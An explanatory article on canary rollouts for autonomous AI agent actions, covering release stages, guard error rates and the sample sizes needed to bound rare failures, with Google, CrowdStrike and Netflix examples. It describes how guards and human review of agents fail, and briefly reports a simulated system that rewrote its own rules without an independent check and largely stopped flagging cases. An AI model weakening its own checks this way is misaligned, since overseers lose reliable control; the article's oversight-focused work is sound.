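# Canary rollout of autonomous AI actions: stages, error thresholds and sample sizes

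## What a staged release of AI actions is and which error rates it measures

A canary rollout releases a system in stages. The new system first handles a small share of real work, and its operators give it more only if it passes a test they set beforehand. Software companies release ordinary programs this way, and operators of AI agents can use the same method to decide when an agent may act without a person approving each step.

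An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a goal over several steps, and most current agents run on a large language model. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and computer services, reserves the word "agentic" for systems that keep track of their state from step to step, choose tools or actions, and carry out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps. An action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as running a command, sending a payment, renewing a prescription or deleting a customer's file. Reading the file is not an action in this sense because it changes nothing.

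A guard is a check that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action before it runs. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier or a second AI model. In *StepGuard* (2026), for example, a model inspects each tool call. Safe calls go ahead, but an unsafe call is blocked and the agent receives a message prompting it to reconsider.

The word "canary" comes from coal mining. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that miners took canaries underground because the birds are smaller and breathe faster than people, so dangerous gases affect them sooner. According to the same guide, releases are tested on real users because some defects appear only under real traffic.

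### The usual stages

Published lists of stages differ in length but follow a similar order. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends seven stages, starting with tests on old failures and ending with monitoring in production. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists six. Both put simulators before any contact with live work. For an agent whose actions must pass a guard, the usual sequence is replay of past cases, shadow mode, approval of every action, unattended action within a cap, unattended action with an audit sample, and full release.

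Replay means giving the agent the records of past cases and comparing its proposals with what people did or should have done. It takes few resources, and engineers can repeat it after every change. Qi and colleagues suggest replaying a growing collection of known failures and near misses. But *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that replayed cases come with hindsight, because somebody has already noticed that something went wrong and kept the relevant data. Cases that nobody detected or documented are under-represented.

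*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on guards, argues that replaying logs from runs without a guard may not show a guarded agent's error rates if blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next. For example, an agent blocked from deleting a file might try to overwrite it instead, and the old logs would not contain that second attempt.

In shadow mode, the agent works on real, current inputs and logs what it would have done, while a person or the existing system does the work. Operators learn what the agent proposes on current cases, how often it meets something unfamiliar, and which actions the guard would have allowed or blocked. They do not learn what those actions would have caused. A command that looks right in the log might have failed, conflicted with another process, or caused problems downstream. Because the first proposed action never runs, every later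 step in the same task depends on a guess about its result. Some of these effects can be tested before production. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends that a workflow write to a disposable copy when its real write path needs testing. It calls this "shadow evaluation" and uses "staged" for a preview of proposed actions, so a report that an agent "passed shadow" could mean either that its actions were only logged or that they ran on a copy.

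Approval of every action is the first stage at which the agent changes anything real. The agent proposes, a person confirms, and the action runs. Operators see consequences for the first time, and they accumulate a record of approvals that looks like ready-made evidence of reliability. I

t is weaker evidence than it looks, because people approve harmful requests too.

In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. The number fell to 39 with a chronological log and 29 with the paper's own prompt design, though the difference between the log and the paper's design could be chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the paper's design.

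Outside an experiment, nobody knows which requests were unsafe, so the operator can measure only how often reviewers intervene. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for promoting agents skill by skill, acknowledges that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The second becomes more likely as volume grows. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a rule-based guard for company agents, warns that teams with too many low-risk cases to review start to approve mechanically or bypass the check. Even careful review is not enough, because a run of clean approvals puts an upper limit only on the failure rate under review, while the operator needs the rate without review (*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, 2026).

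In the canary stage itself, the agent acts within a cap, and the guard approves or blocks each action without human review. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the cap may apply to traffic, permissions, workload or the scope of execution, and the stage needs an explicit stop condition and somebody with the authority to stop it. The agent must also stay the same throughout, so that operators are watching the system that passed the earlier tests. AWS's guidance on agents, *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, suggests starting a new version at 5–10% of traffic and being able to restore the old one within five minutes.

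Restoring the old version does not reverse a payment, however. For agents that change records or trigger outside processes, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be more suitable than a live canary. The capped stage shows what happens when the agent acts alone, but it provides little evidence about harms that are rare relative to the number of actions under the cap, and it can miss harms that take time to appear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a code change that a team merges and then reverts after a failure in production. Unless the operator links that failure to the original action, the record counts the action as a success.

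Once the cap is large or has been removed, reviewers cannot check every action. Instead, they check an audit sample of allowed actions for harm after the fact, with each action drawn at random with known probability. The random draw lets the operator estimate how much harm got through in total, including harm that nobody complained about. The sample contains no blocked actions, so it gives no information about harmless work that the guard stopped. Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate.

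Full release removes the fixed limit on exposure, and operators rely on monitoring and incident reports. The system now takes enough actions for very rare harms to occur, but they are recorded only if someone notices them. Zhao and colleagues would return a fully released system to shadow mode if unsupported actions increased or the data it receives changed, and keep it there until replay and canary evidence supported its authority again.

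Evidence from the later stages is scarce. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems for running computer services and found 14 that only advise, six that investigate without changing anything, and two that can make changes. Neither of those two was supported by a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A proposed action is harmful or harmless, and the guard either allows or blocks it. Operators use the counts of these four possible outcomes to compute three rates, each with a different denominator.

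- The false-allow rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the guard allows. Other names for it are miss rate and false-negative rate.
- The false-block rate is the share of harmless proposed actions that the guard blocks, also known as the false-positive rate.
- The false omission rate is the share of allowed actions that are harmful.

The names "positive" and "negative" follow the convention in *FAVA* (2026), a paper on checking agents' permissions, where the positive class consists of the actions that the guard should block.

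Suppose the guard checks 100,000 proposed actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its false-allow rate is 17% and its false-block rate is 0.4%, the figures Anthropic has reported for the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code.

| | Guard allows | Guard blocks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 99,500 | about 400 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 99,517 | about 483 | 100,000 |

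The guard lets 17 harmful actions run. Its false omission rate is 17 divided by the 99,517 actions it allows, or about 0.017%, which is a thousandth of its false-allow rate on the same day. It also blocks about 400 harmless actions, so roughly five of every six blocks stop legitimate work, even though the false-block rate is under half a percent.

"False-allow rate" could mean either 17% or 0.017% unless the denominator is stated, and papers use similar names for both quantities. The "false acceptance rate" in *AgentGuardian* (2026) measures how often misleading input gets past the guard, so it corresponds to the 17%. The "false commit rate" in *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), which covers agents that merge database records, divides false changes by all changes that went through, so it corresponds to the 0.017%. *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, uses two denominators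 for one measure. Its formula averages executed harm over all proposed actions, including blocked ones, but the text says a 1% limit applies to the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. If the guard blocked half of all proposals, harmful actions equal to 1% of proposals would be 2% of the actions that ran.

What links the two rates is the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful before the guard acts. Write *p* for the base rate, *m* for the false-allow rate and *b* for the false-block rate. Then

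false omission rate = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

The numerator is the share of all proposals that are harmful and that the guard allows. The denominator is the share of all proposals that the guard allows. When harm is rare and the guard blocks little, the denominator is close to 1, so the false omission rate is roughly *p* times *m*, which here is 0.001 × 0.17, or 0.017%.

A very low false omission rate therefore does not prove that a guard is good. In the example, a guard that allowed everything would have a false omission rate of 0.1%, because 99.9% of the proposals were harmless.

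Benchmark results are also hard to apply to live work because the false omission rate depends on the base rate. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested language models on requests whose correct answer came from a formal permission system. The small model Qwen3.5-9B approved 258 of 436 forbidden requests and denied 100 of 745 permitted ones. If forbidden requests stand in for harmful ones, its false-allow rate was 59% and its false-block rate 13%. Of the 903 requests it approved, 258 were forbidden, a false omission rate of 29%. But more than a third of the test requests were forbidden. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the same two error rates would give a false omission rate of about 0.07%.

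Operators also need the false-block rate, because lowering one of a guard's error rates can raise the other. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guards that score each action and flag it above a threshold. At the settings that flagged no harmless cases, a guard using a Llama model missed 75.0% of unauthorized actions and one using a Gemma model missed 62.5%. The test had only 24 underlying cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a high miss rate is expected at such settings. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports a starker example from simulated changes to a credit-screening system. In one setting, a version that rewrote its own rules without an independent check matched the ideal false-positive rate but missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, because it had largely stopped flagging.

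Neither error rate can be calculated from the logs alone. To find the false-block rate, someone has to judge whether the blocked actions were harmless. *POLAR* (2026) tabulates the tool calls that its guard blocked most often, but states that without such judgments the list cannot establish how many blocks were wrong or how much harm they prevented. To find the false-allow rate, someone has to identify the harmful actions among both the blocked and the allowed ones, and there are few of them in live work. Developers therefore often measure this rate on planted or collected harmful examples, and the result depends on how closely those examples resemble what the agent will actually propose.

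### What a clean record leaves open

If an agent completes ten actions and none does harm, its observed failure rate is zero, but ten actions are too few to show that its true rate is close to zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives 25.9% as the upper bound at 95% confidence, meaning the largest failure rate that ten trials without a failure cannot rule out. An agent that failed 25.9% of the time would still get through ten trials without a failure about one time in twenty. An agent with a higher failure rate would do so less often, and the convention is to rule such rates out.

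"95% confidence" describes the method rather than the particular agent. If many operators computed such bounds from their own records, no more than about one in twenty would get a bound below their system's true failure rate. The bound is also higher than a best guess would be. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely before the trials, the chance of a failure on the eleventh trial would be about 8.3%.

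The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent and its work stay the same. It also applies only to the error rate that was measured. An audit of allowed actions bounds the false omission rate, while a test on harmful examples bounds the false-allow rate. A low bound doesn't rule out failures. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% will fail five times on average in 1,000 actions.

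In the example of the 100,000 actions, an auditor who checked 1,000 allowed actions at random would find no harmful one about 84% of the time. Without a guard, the auditor would still find none about 37% of the time. Finding no harmful action in an audit of that size therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the guard does nothing.

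## How many actions it takes to bound or estimate a rare failure rate

The audit of 1,000 allowed actions was too small to distinguish the example guard from no guard. A short calculation gives the sample size it needed, again assuming independent actions and a constant failure rate.

### The zero-failure rule

Call the failure probability *e*. One action goes well with probability 1 − *e*, so *N* actions in a row all go well with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The operator picks a small number *d* and treats *e* as excluded if a clean run would have had at most that chance of happening. At 95% confidence, *d* is 0.05. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

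(1 − *e*)^*N* = *d*, so *N* = ln *d* / ln(1 − *e*)

For a failure rate of 1%, ln 0.05 is about −2.996 and ln 0.99 is about −0.01005. Their quotient is 298.1, so the operator needs 299 actions without a failure. The other entries in the table come from the same formula.

| Failure rate to exclude | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
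| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of actions needed by only 2.3, while bounding a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. In the example from the previous section, 0.1% of allowed actions would be harmful if the guard did nothing. To rule that out at 95% confidence, an audit would have to check 2,995 allowed actions and find none harmful.

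The rule of three is a shortcut for the 95% column. −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3, and ln(1 − *e*) is very nearly −*e* when *e* is small, so the formula becomes *N* ≈ 3/*e*. After *N* actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*N*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. For 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 respectively (Iyer, 2015, *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*). The shortcut is rough for short runs, giving 30% for ten clean trials when the exact bound is 25.9%. Iyer considers it satisfactory for 30 or more trials. Its error is always on the safe side, because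 3/*N* is slightly larger than the exact bound.

Surgeons, like operators of AI agents, have had trouble judging risk from records with no failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. By the rule of three, the individual series could rule out only rates above 4 in 1,000 at best and above 12 in 100 at worst. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

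### When some actions fail

An operator who sees one failure in 3,000 actions can still compute a bound. The reasoning is the same, except that "no failures" becomes "no more failures than the test produced". For *k* failures in *N* actions, the upper bound is the rate *e* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is exactly *d*:

sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of C(*N*, *i*) × *e*^*i* × (1 − *e*)^(*N* − *i*) = *d*

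Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *N* actions fail. The solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound, introduced in 1934. With *k* = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure rule. For larger *k* it has no simple closed form, but statistics packages can compute it.

When failures are rare and independent, a Poisson approximation is good enough, and its upper limits on the expected number of failures do not depend on the number of actions, *N*. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026) lists these limits. At 95% confidence, the limit is 3.00 after no observed failures, 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three. Dividing the limit by *N* gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

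| Failures seen | Limit on the expected count | Upper bound if *N* = 3,000 | Actions needed to exclude 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.26% | about 7,750 |

One failure in 3,000 actions is an observed rate of 0.033%, but the upper bound on the true rate is almost five times that. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern at a looser standard. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 test runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. With two failures, the observed rate is only 1.9%. The number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the permitted one.

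The Clopper-Pearson bound is called "exact" because its true confidence never falls below the stated level. Some regulators require exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). The bound is usually more cautious than stated because failures come in whole numbers, so its true confidence generally cannot equal 95% exactly and is higher instead. With 20 trials, an upper bound labelled 97.5% commonly holds more than 98.5% of the time. An operator deciding whether to let an agent act alone can usually accept this extra caution, since it delays a promotion rather than granting one too early.

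### Bounding a rate and estimating it

A bound is a value that the failure rate is probably below, but the true rate could be far lower. After 3,000 actions without a failure, for example, the data are compatible with a true rate of 0.05% or of one in ten million. A bound is enough for an operator who only needs to know whether the rate is under a limit. Forecasting next year's incidents or comparing two guards requires an estimate, which requires observed failures.

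Regulatory guidance for drugs uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that did not appear in trials and emerged only after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make such a side effect look more common than it is. Three divided by the number of patients is an upper bound on the rate rather than an estimate of it, and the bound is high when the trial is small.

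To see what an estimate costs, suppose the operator wants the observed rate to fall within a fraction *r* of the true one, so that *r* = 0.3 means within 30%. Over repeated tests of *n* actions, the observed rate scatters around *e* with a standard deviation of √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). Let *z* be the number of standard deviations that covers the desired share of tests: 1.645 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%, counting errors in both directions. Setting *z* standard deviations equal to *r* × *e* and solving for *n* gives

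*n* = (*z*/*r*)² × (1 − *e*)/*e*

Multiplying both sides by *e* makes the left side the expected number of failures. If *e* is small, the right side is close to (*z*/*r*)², which does not depend on the failure rate. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how many failures the test finds, and more actions help only because they produce more failures.

Testers of fingerprint and face recognition know a special case of this as the rule of 30. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by Mansfield and Wayman, states that 30 errors are needed for 90% confidence that the true rate lies within 30% of the observed one. The formula gives the same number, since (1.645/0.3)² is 30.07. If 3,000 independent trials produce 30 errors, the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3% with 90% confidence. For a rate of 0.1%, the tester needs 30,000 trials, ten times as many as it takes to rule out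 that rate when no errors occur. Eleven errors are enough for a precision of plus or minus 50%.

Iyer gives the number of errors for other combinations. The last column converts them into actions for an agent that fails once in 1,000.

| Precision | Failures at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% | Actions at 95%, if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±30% | 30 | 50 | 92 | 50,000 |
| ±20% | 73 | 103 | 187 | 103,000 |
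| ±10% | 276 | 386 | 680 | 386,000 |

The simple formula gives 43 failures where Iyer has 50. It relies on a bell-curve approximation, which becomes less accurate with fewer failures, so the top row of the table is safer to use than the formula.

More common failures take far fewer samples to measure. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, quotes a Swedish hospital study whose planners expected preventable harm in about 5% of admissions and chose a sample of 2,000 to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. One percentage point is 20% of the expected rate, and the formula gives about 1,825 admissions for that relative precision. The planners also drew extra records because they expected 10% to be missing or incomplete. Auditors of agent actions should sample extra records too, since some logs will not contain enough to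 judge whether harm occurred.

Iyer warns against reading the rule of 30 as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because the tester then can't know in advance how long the test will be. The rule is for planning, where the tester guesses the error rate and then chooses *N* so that about 30 errors are likely. Relatedly, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that bounds built for a fixed sample size generally lose their guarantee if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop.

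A team also has to choose between a bound and an estimate before it sees the data. Physicists call it "flip-flopping" when an experimenter looks at the count and then decides whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided range. *Statistics* explains that flip-flopping makes the reported confidence too high for some true rates, even though each method is sound by itself.

### Tests that a good system can pass

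The zero-failure test protects the operator from promoting a bad system, but it also often rejects good ones. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the system's true failure rate is 0.05%. Its chance of completing 2,995 actions without a failure is 0.9995^2,995, or 22%, so the test would reject it about 78% of the time even though it meets the requirement.

The example guard, with a false omission rate of 0.017%, would do better but still fail the audit about 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000, 58 times below the limit. An operator therefore learns little from a failed test about whether the system was unacceptable.

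The remedy is to run a longer test and allow a few failures, as factories do when they inspect batches of goods. An acceptance plan sets the number of actions *N* and the number of permitted failures *c* before the test starts, and the system passes if it fails at most *c* times. Under each plan below, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. The plans differ in how likely a system with a lower failure rate is to pass.

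| Failures permitted | Actions | Passes if true rate is 0.05% | If 0.02% | If 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | 99.9% | almost always |

Under the plan with 7,760 actions and three permitted failures, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, right at the limit, produces 7.76 failures on average. It has a 5% chance of producing three or fewer, which is the operator's risk of promoting it. A system with a true rate of 0.02%, five times better than the limit, produces 1.55 failures on average and has a 93% chance of passing, so the risk of rejecting it is 7%. Any acceptance plan should state both risks and the failure rates they refer to, because "95% confidence" gives only the first risk.

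A system whose failure rate is half the limit is hard to distinguish from one that exceeds it. A test that gives the better system a 90% chance of passing needs about 25,500 actions and must allow up to 17 failures. Most teams would do better to require a failure rate well below the limit than to run a test this large.

Operators may be uneasy about permitting any failures, and they have reason to be when the actions can do harm. Each failure in a live test has real consequences, such as a payment sent to the wrong account or a deleted file. The operator can stop the three-failure plan at the fourth failure without changing the chance of passing, because the test has already failed. This limits the harm to four actions, compared with one in the zero-failure test, provided that somebody notices each failure as it happens. Whether four failures are tolerable depends on what the actions are,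 which none of these formulas takes into account. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* acknowledges that a rare failure missed in testing could be very damaging and that its own bound does not reflect the damage either.

The number of permitted failures must be fixed before the test starts. Suppose the operator plans for 2,995 actions with no failures, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 4,750 with one failure permitted. Each plan alone would give a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. Using one after the other raises that chance to about 7.6%, because the system can pass at either point.

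### Why the false-allow rate takes longer

The failure rates so far are measured over all the actions in a test, but the false-allow rate is measured only over harmful proposals. Harmless actions, which make up most live work, therefore don't add to its sample.

Suppose the true false-allow rate is 5% and the operator wants to estimate it to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. The calculation is the one used for relative precision, with the error stated in points:

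*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456.2

To estimate the false-allow rate, the operator needs 457 harmful proposals. If 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful, someone has to find those 457 among roughly 457,000. Bounding the rate takes fewer. To rule out a false-allow rate of 1% or higher, the operator needs 299 harmful proposals, all blocked, and would have to go through about 299,000 proposals in live work to find them.

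Planting harmful proposals avoids the wait for live ones, since developers can produce 457 in a day. But if live attempts look different, adding more planted ones only narrows the range around a wrong estimate. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* describes the same limit in biometric tests, where beyond a certain sample size, errors from an unrepresentative setting or group of volunteers exceed those from having too few samples.

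Realistic planted attacks can greatly reduce the amount of auditing needed. Suppose the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.005% of proposals are both harmful and allowed. Direct auditing requires checking about 59,900 allowed actions and finding none of them harmful. The operator can instead bound the base rate (the share of proposals that are harmful) and the false-allow rate (the share of harmful proposals that are allowed), then multiply the two bounds. Each bound needs 97.5% confidence to keep 95% confidence in the product. A random sample of 3,688 live proposals with no harmful ones puts the base rate below 0.1%, and 72 planted attacks, all blocked, put the false-allow rate below 5%. Together, these 3,760 checks give the required bound of 0.005%, provided the planted attacks are as hard to catch as real ones. The direct audit doesn't need that assumption, so there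 is a strong reason to run one as well once the agent has enough traffic.

### Using what was known before the test

Most operators already know something about the failure rate, perhaps from running an earlier version of the agent for months or the same version on similar work. Bayesian methods include this knowledge in the calculation. The operator expresses it as a probability distribution over plausible failure rates, called the prior, and then updates that distribution with the test results.

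The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which has mean α/(α + β). After *k* failures in *n* actions, it becomes Beta(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that the prior is equivalent to having already observed α failures in α + β cases.

With α = 1, the probability that the true rate exceeds *e* after *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *e*)^(β + *n*), which is the zero-failure rule with β extra clean actions. Suppose the operator's prior is Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1%, and the agent then completes 2,000 actions without a failure. The upper bound is 0.1%, as if the test had included 2,999 actions, compared with 0.15% without the prior. A third of the evidence comes from before the test, and the operator should be able to explain its source. Clean actions under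 human approval would be a poor source, because the agent is about to work without that approval.

The operator can also use the updated distribution to forecast failures. In the example, it is Beta(1, 2,999), whose mean is 1 in 3,000, so the operator should expect 3.3 failures over the next 10,000 actions. Because the rate is uncertain, the number of failures follows a wider distribution, the Beta-Binomial. The chance of no failures is 23%, and the chance of ten or more is about 7%. If the rate were known to be exactly 1 in 3,000, the chance of ten or more would be only about 0.2%. An operator who plans from the average alone will therefore see high failure counts far more often than expected.

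The method's weakness is that when a test finds no failures, the result depends much more on the prior. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a dye injected for X-ray images. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives almost the same bound. But when they chose a prior centred on the old dye's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, the bound fell to 0.11%. By the counting interpretation, that prior was equivalent to data from only 28 patients. It had such a large effect because it put most of its weight on rates very near zero, and the absence of reactions in 167 patients was consistent with those rates.

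Priors meant to contain no information don't solve the problem. Statisticians use several, and these give very different results when there are few trials and no failures. For ten trials without a failure, Winkler and colleagues found upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which symmetric prior they chose.

They conclude that an analyst should be candid rather than conservative, using everything known and reporting the full distribution. The case of Smith, one of the authors, is a good argument against using the upper bound for every purpose. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives, for a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate would have put the chance that she was ill at about 2%. Using a prior based on expert advice and the mean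 of the updated distribution put it at about 5%. Assuming a high false-positive rate is cautious when judging the test, but it understates the risk to the child. Similarly, an operator who used the upper bound on a guard's false-block rate to decide whether to investigate a blocked action would underestimate the chance that the block was correct.

It is harder to rely on people to be candid about their choice of prior when they also want the agent promoted. For deciding whether to let an agent act alone, the bound without a prior is the better default, and a Bayesian result should appear next to it to show how much the prior contributed.

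### Actions that fail together

These numbers hold only if actions fail independently, and an agent's actions usually don't. An agent may misread a customer's instructions at the start of a session and then make forty wrong changes. If the task is easy, it may make a hundred safe changes, but those provide little more evidence about its failure rate than the first ten did.

Biometric testers face the same problem when one volunteer supplies many fingerprints. According to *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, ten samples from each of 100 people give less information about the error rate than one from each of 1,000, because error rates differ between people and extra samples from the same people don't average out those differences. The guide's first recommendation on test size is to recruit as many people as practical, and only then to collect more samples from each.

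Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each session contains *s* actions, it is

design effect = 1 + (*s* − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how far actions in the same session share their outcome. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if a session's actions all fail or all succeed. Dividing the number of actions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent actions that would be equally informative.

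Suppose an agent completes 3,000 actions without a failure, in 30 sessions of 100 actions each.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound eleven times worse. Shorter sessions would greatly reduce this effect. At the same correlation, 3,000 actions in 1,000 sessions of three have a design effect of 1.2 and an effective sample size of 2,500.

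An operator cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because it doesn't show whether failures would have come singly or in bunches. The operator has to estimate ρ from earlier data that includes failures, or guess it. The design effect is also only approximate here, because statisticians derived it for the variance of an estimate, not for a bound after zero failures.

An operator can avoid both difficulties by counting sessions instead of actions. Thirty clean sessions of 100 actions each show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful sessions is at most 9.5%. If actions fail independently, this is equivalent to a limit of 0.1% per action, because an agent with that failure rate would do harm in 9.5% of its sessions. If they don't, only the session limit still holds. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean sessions, or 29,900 actions.

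Sessions can also be related, for example when they come from the same customer or start from the same faulty template. The operator then has to count customers or templates instead of sessions. A statistical test on a record with no failures will not reveal these relationships. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task. It similarly warns that its certificates depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can change the result substantially.

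## Software canaries: comparing versions and stopping early

The bounds in the previous section compare one system with a fixed limit. Teams that release ordinary software usually ask the easier question of whether the new version does worse than the current one. On a busy service they can often answer it within minutes, and statistical methods let them monitor the data continuously without being misled by chance.

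### The canary, the control and the error budget

In Google's terminology, the canary is the part of the service that receives the new version, and the control is the rest. Both run at the same time, so changes in traffic affect both. If a team instead replaces the old version everywhere and compares the figures before and after, it may mistake a difference between weekday and weekend traffic for an effect of the new version.

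In Google's worked example, a version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives 5% of the traffic, those failures amount to 1% of all requests, which could look like background noise on a chart of the whole service. The monitoring therefore has to show the canary and the control separately.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the error budget, which is the number of failures a service can have in a given period and still meet its reliability target. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99%, which leaves a budget of 250 failures. If traffic is even through the day, the faulty version would use up that budget in 43 seconds after a full release, and in just over 14 minutes as a 5% canary. The canary therefore gives the team twenty times as long to notice the fault. Most outages of Google's services come from deploying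 a change, according to Roth (2015), and the company uses the budget to decide how much of that risk to accept.

The team must also choose what to measure and for how long. Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Each extra metric needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour, and operators start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms. The canary should run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests, preferably at a busy time, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Google suggests starting with a small stage that checks only for crashes, failed requests and other obvious failures. Later stages can be larger and use subtler metrics.

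There is little public evidence of how much canaries help. Google Cloud cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows machines without a canary. Its product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But it did not stage the release of its small files of detection rules, which it classed as configuration data rather than code.

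According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because every test and every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, a new rule specified a value for that field. The program that checked rules before release passed it, because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. When sensors tried to read the missing value, they read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

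CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists earlier successful deployments among the reasons for trusting the update. There were four, in March and April, and none of them used the 21st field. They therefore provided no evidence about that field, and more deployments of the same kind would not have provided any.

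If CrowdStrike had first released the update to 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. But a crashed machine reports no errors, so the team would have had to notice that those machines had stopped sending data. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing and now releases updates to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period after each.

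### Automated comparison at Netflix

Sanden (2015), a presentation on Netflix's release process, describes a setup in which 88 servers keep the old version, six run the new one as the canary, and another six run the old one as a control. Software compares the canary with the control on a set of metrics every few minutes and produces a score for a go or no-go decision.

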